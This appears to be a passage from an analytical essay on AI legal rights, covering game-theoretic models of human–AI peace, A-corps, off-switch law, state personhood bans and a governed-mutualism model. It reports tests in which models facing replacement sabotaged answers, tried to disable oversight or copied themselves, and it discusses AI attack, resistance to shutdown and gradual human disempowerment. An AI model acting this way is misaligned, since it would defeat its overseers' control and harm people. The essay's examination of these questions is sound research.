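If the AI system keeps the peace, people get a payoff of 3 by attacking and 2 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 1 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI system. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had kept the peace.

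Now suppose contract and property rights make possible trade worth 2 to each side under peace. Each side then gets 4 from peace and still only 3 from attacking a peaceful party, so neither gains by breaking the peace.

A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1 instead of 0. War therefore remains a stable outcome, and each side's choice depends on how far it trusts the other. If it thinks the other will keep the peace with probability *p*, peace is worth 4*p* and attacking is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so peace is better only if *p* is above one half. If trade were worth 10 instead of 2, *p* would only need to be above one tenth. Salib and Goldstein describe cooperation as the dominant strategy once AI systems have contract rights, but war is also a stable outcome under their own payoffs, so the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it.

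The game also shows why they reject a bare right not to be deleted. Such a right reduces what the machine loses in defeat by reducing what people gain from victory. To stop the machine from fighting back, the right would have to leave it with more than 1, and people with less than 2 of the 3 they would have won. People would then prefer peace, and the machine could gain 3 by attacking them. The right can work if the prize for winning is larger, but small changes to the payoffs undo this result. Contracts avoid the problem because both sides gain. They need property rights, so that AI systems can keep their earnings, and a right to claim damages, so that people cannot extort those earnings by threatening to destroy the systems.

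In Salib and Goldstein's version, a successful attack is worth 5,000 and each trade is worth 3, so trade is worth more than conquest after 1,667 trades. This calculation leaves out that later gains may count for less. They say that allowing for it would only increase the number of trades needed, but sometimes no number is enough. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series adds up to only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. With billions of trades a year, the reduction per trade would be tiny. But a risk that the relationship will end also makes later trades count for less, so a system that expects its owner to replace it next month has little reason to value decades of trade.

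### Whether AI systems have goals that courts can influence

A fine can deter an AI system only if the system pursues a goal steadily enough for losing money to matter. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with different goals would replace them. Some of the models slipped subtle mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight or tried to copy themselves to another server. This is evidence of strategic behaviour, but weaker evidence of stable goals, because in some tests the researchers had supplied the goal in their instructions.

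It may also be unclear which system to fine. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine someone asking Claude to speed up a home internet connection. Claude creates 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents that soon cease to exist. Months later, the FBI finds that the connection has been using a defence contractor's network, and nobody can tell which agent decided to use it.

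The three propose an "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could act only with a unique digital certificate, so every contract would be traceable to a human owner. Any goal requires money and computing power, so the AI managers would have a reason to share the certificate only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that shared it with the wrong systems would waste their resources and fail. The surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with stable goals, and fines would influence them.

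This might happen, but nobody has observed it, and a badly run A-corp could hurt many people before it went bankrupt. Human ownership also fits poorly with the safety argument. The AI managers have little to lose if the owner can withdraw all the money, but if the owner can't, the managers have gained much of the independence that worries critics of AI rights. Delaware's AIC has a human owner, so it would test how convenient AI-run companies are but provide little evidence about whether AI rights prevent conflict.

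AI systems would have to trust human courts too. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens can usually own property and enforce contracts without a vote, because a country that confiscated their wealth would lose their trade. But governments do not always act in their economic interest. They also note that the Portuguese Inquisition seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent, which drove other traders away.

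### What people could still sell

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to offer even after machines do every job better, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, which would cost her $500 in lost fees. She pays a slower accountant $300 instead. Similarly, an AI system might hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use its computing power for more valuable work.

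The argument depends on which resource is scarce. People don't need computer chips to live, so an AI system short of chips gains by hiring people. But people do need energy. If a robot used 5 kilowatt-hours to service a server, and a person doing the same job used 50 for food, heating and travel, a system short of energy would choose the robot. It would also have a reason to take the person's energy supply. Restrepo's proof that workers would not lose from AGI has the same weakness.

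Even profitable trade may be worth too little to prevent an attack. In the simple game above, it must add more than 1 to each side's payoff, because an attacker gains 1 over peace without trade. As machines become more powerful, an attack takes fewer resources and is more likely to succeed, so trade has to be worth more. Peace could also break down before trade becomes worth too little. If both sides knew when that point would come, each would expect an attack then and have a reason to attack earlier.

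Some evidence from human societies supports the idea that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious violence today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But neither group in these studies could copy itself or expect to become far more capable than the other within a few years, as AI systems might.

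### Whether rights would weaken human control

Even if humans and AI systems live in peace, people could end up with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. Suppose AI systems own 1 per cent of it and their holdings grow by 20 per cent a year, while people's grow by 3 per cent. The AI systems would own half after about 30 years, without breaking any contracts. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and make no firm recommendation on voting rights. These limits would be hard to enforce against a system that could pay others to do the work.

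Hoel and Aguirre conclude that giving AI systems almost any right, including the right to run a company, would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that disempowers people. This would be a legal route to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Hoel and Aguirre want a human in control of every AI system, a register of systems, and AI decisions that a court can read. They also want developers to choose designs with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

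AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) argues that a sufficiently powerful system might gather wealth even without legal status. That is true, but legal status would make it easier for weaker systems to do the same. It would also let AI systems hold property that courts could confiscate. Whether legal status increases or reduces human control therefore depends on whether regulators can see what the systems own and act before the systems use their wealth to buy political influence.

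Bengio, Suleyman, the historian Yuval Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark worry that rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would still permit a mandatory off switch, even if AI systems had a right to continued existence. Courts already balance one person's rights against another's safety. They would probably allow a suspension that saved the system's weights and current state, but they might object to permanent deletion. This largely answers the legal worry, but it does less to remove the system's reason to resist, because an indefinite suspension would obstruct its goals almost as much as deletion.

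### The case for a ban

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* rejects legal personhood for AI and adds that developers should not build systems that would deserve it. If machines can be conscious, not building such systems would avoid a choice between mistreating them and giving them power. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so a developer could break the rule without knowing it.

Legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed them, according to AI Frontiers. Idaho's law began mainly as a response to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature, and AI was only a minor part of it. Newer bills go further. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, for example, would declare all AI systems "non-sentient" and bar them from marriage. Whether a machine has experiences is a factual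 question, so a legislature cannot settle it by vote the way it can decide who may marry or own property.

Some sponsors have religious reasons. Thaddeus Claggett of Ohio cites the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that others worry companies would blame their software for harm and avoid paying. Zucca's analysis gives that fear a sound economic basis. But even with a ban on personhood, a customer injured by an AI agent may get nothing if no human was careless. The Declaration deals with this in a separate clause against using AI to avoid liability. A law that made the company responsible whether or not it was at fault would protect the customer more directly than a ban.

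The bans change little at present because AI systems have no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from extending personhood case by case. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, suggests that courts might do this by analogy with corporate rights. AI Frontiers points out that the bans do not settle whether AI systems may run a company, which is already a legal person. Opponents of AI personhood therefore have more reason to watch Delaware's bill than to pass another declaration about sentience. A legislature can repeal a ban if the evidence changes, but it would be much harder to take property and contracts away from AI systems that businesses had come to depend on.

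### Coexistence as governed mutual benefit

People and machines could also depend on each other without machines having rights. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance". Like Licklider, Chakraborty borrows from biology, where partnerships between species last only while both gain and neither can freely exploit the other. In this account, AI systems supply prediction, memory and physical help, while people supply data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. Governance includes monitoring systems in use, releasing them in stages and being able to reverse a release.

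His model represents people and AI systems as a network with physical, psychological and social layers. It scores coexistence as

J = αS + βU + γR + δD − λC,

where S is safety, U is usefulness to both sides, R is how easily people can reverse a change, D is room to develop within limits, and C is conflict. The Greek letters are weights. Chakraborty derives conditions under which the network settles into a single stable state. In his simulations, governed mutualism scores highly and neither side dominates. Too little or too much governance can lead to domination, to an arrangement that benefits people little but is hard to leave, or to stifled development.

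These results come from equations, not from observing people with AI systems. The equations include governance as a stabilising force, so the finding that it stabilises coexistence follows partly from the assumptions. The score also depends on the weights. If a system scores 0.9 for safety, 0.9 for usefulness, 0.2 for reversibility, 0.8 for development and 0.1 for conflict, it gets 2.7 with equal weights of 1. A more cautious system with scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gets 2.6. Doubling the weight on reversibility puts the cautious system ahead, 3.5 to 2.9. A company selling the first system would choose a different weight from a worker who might have to live with it.
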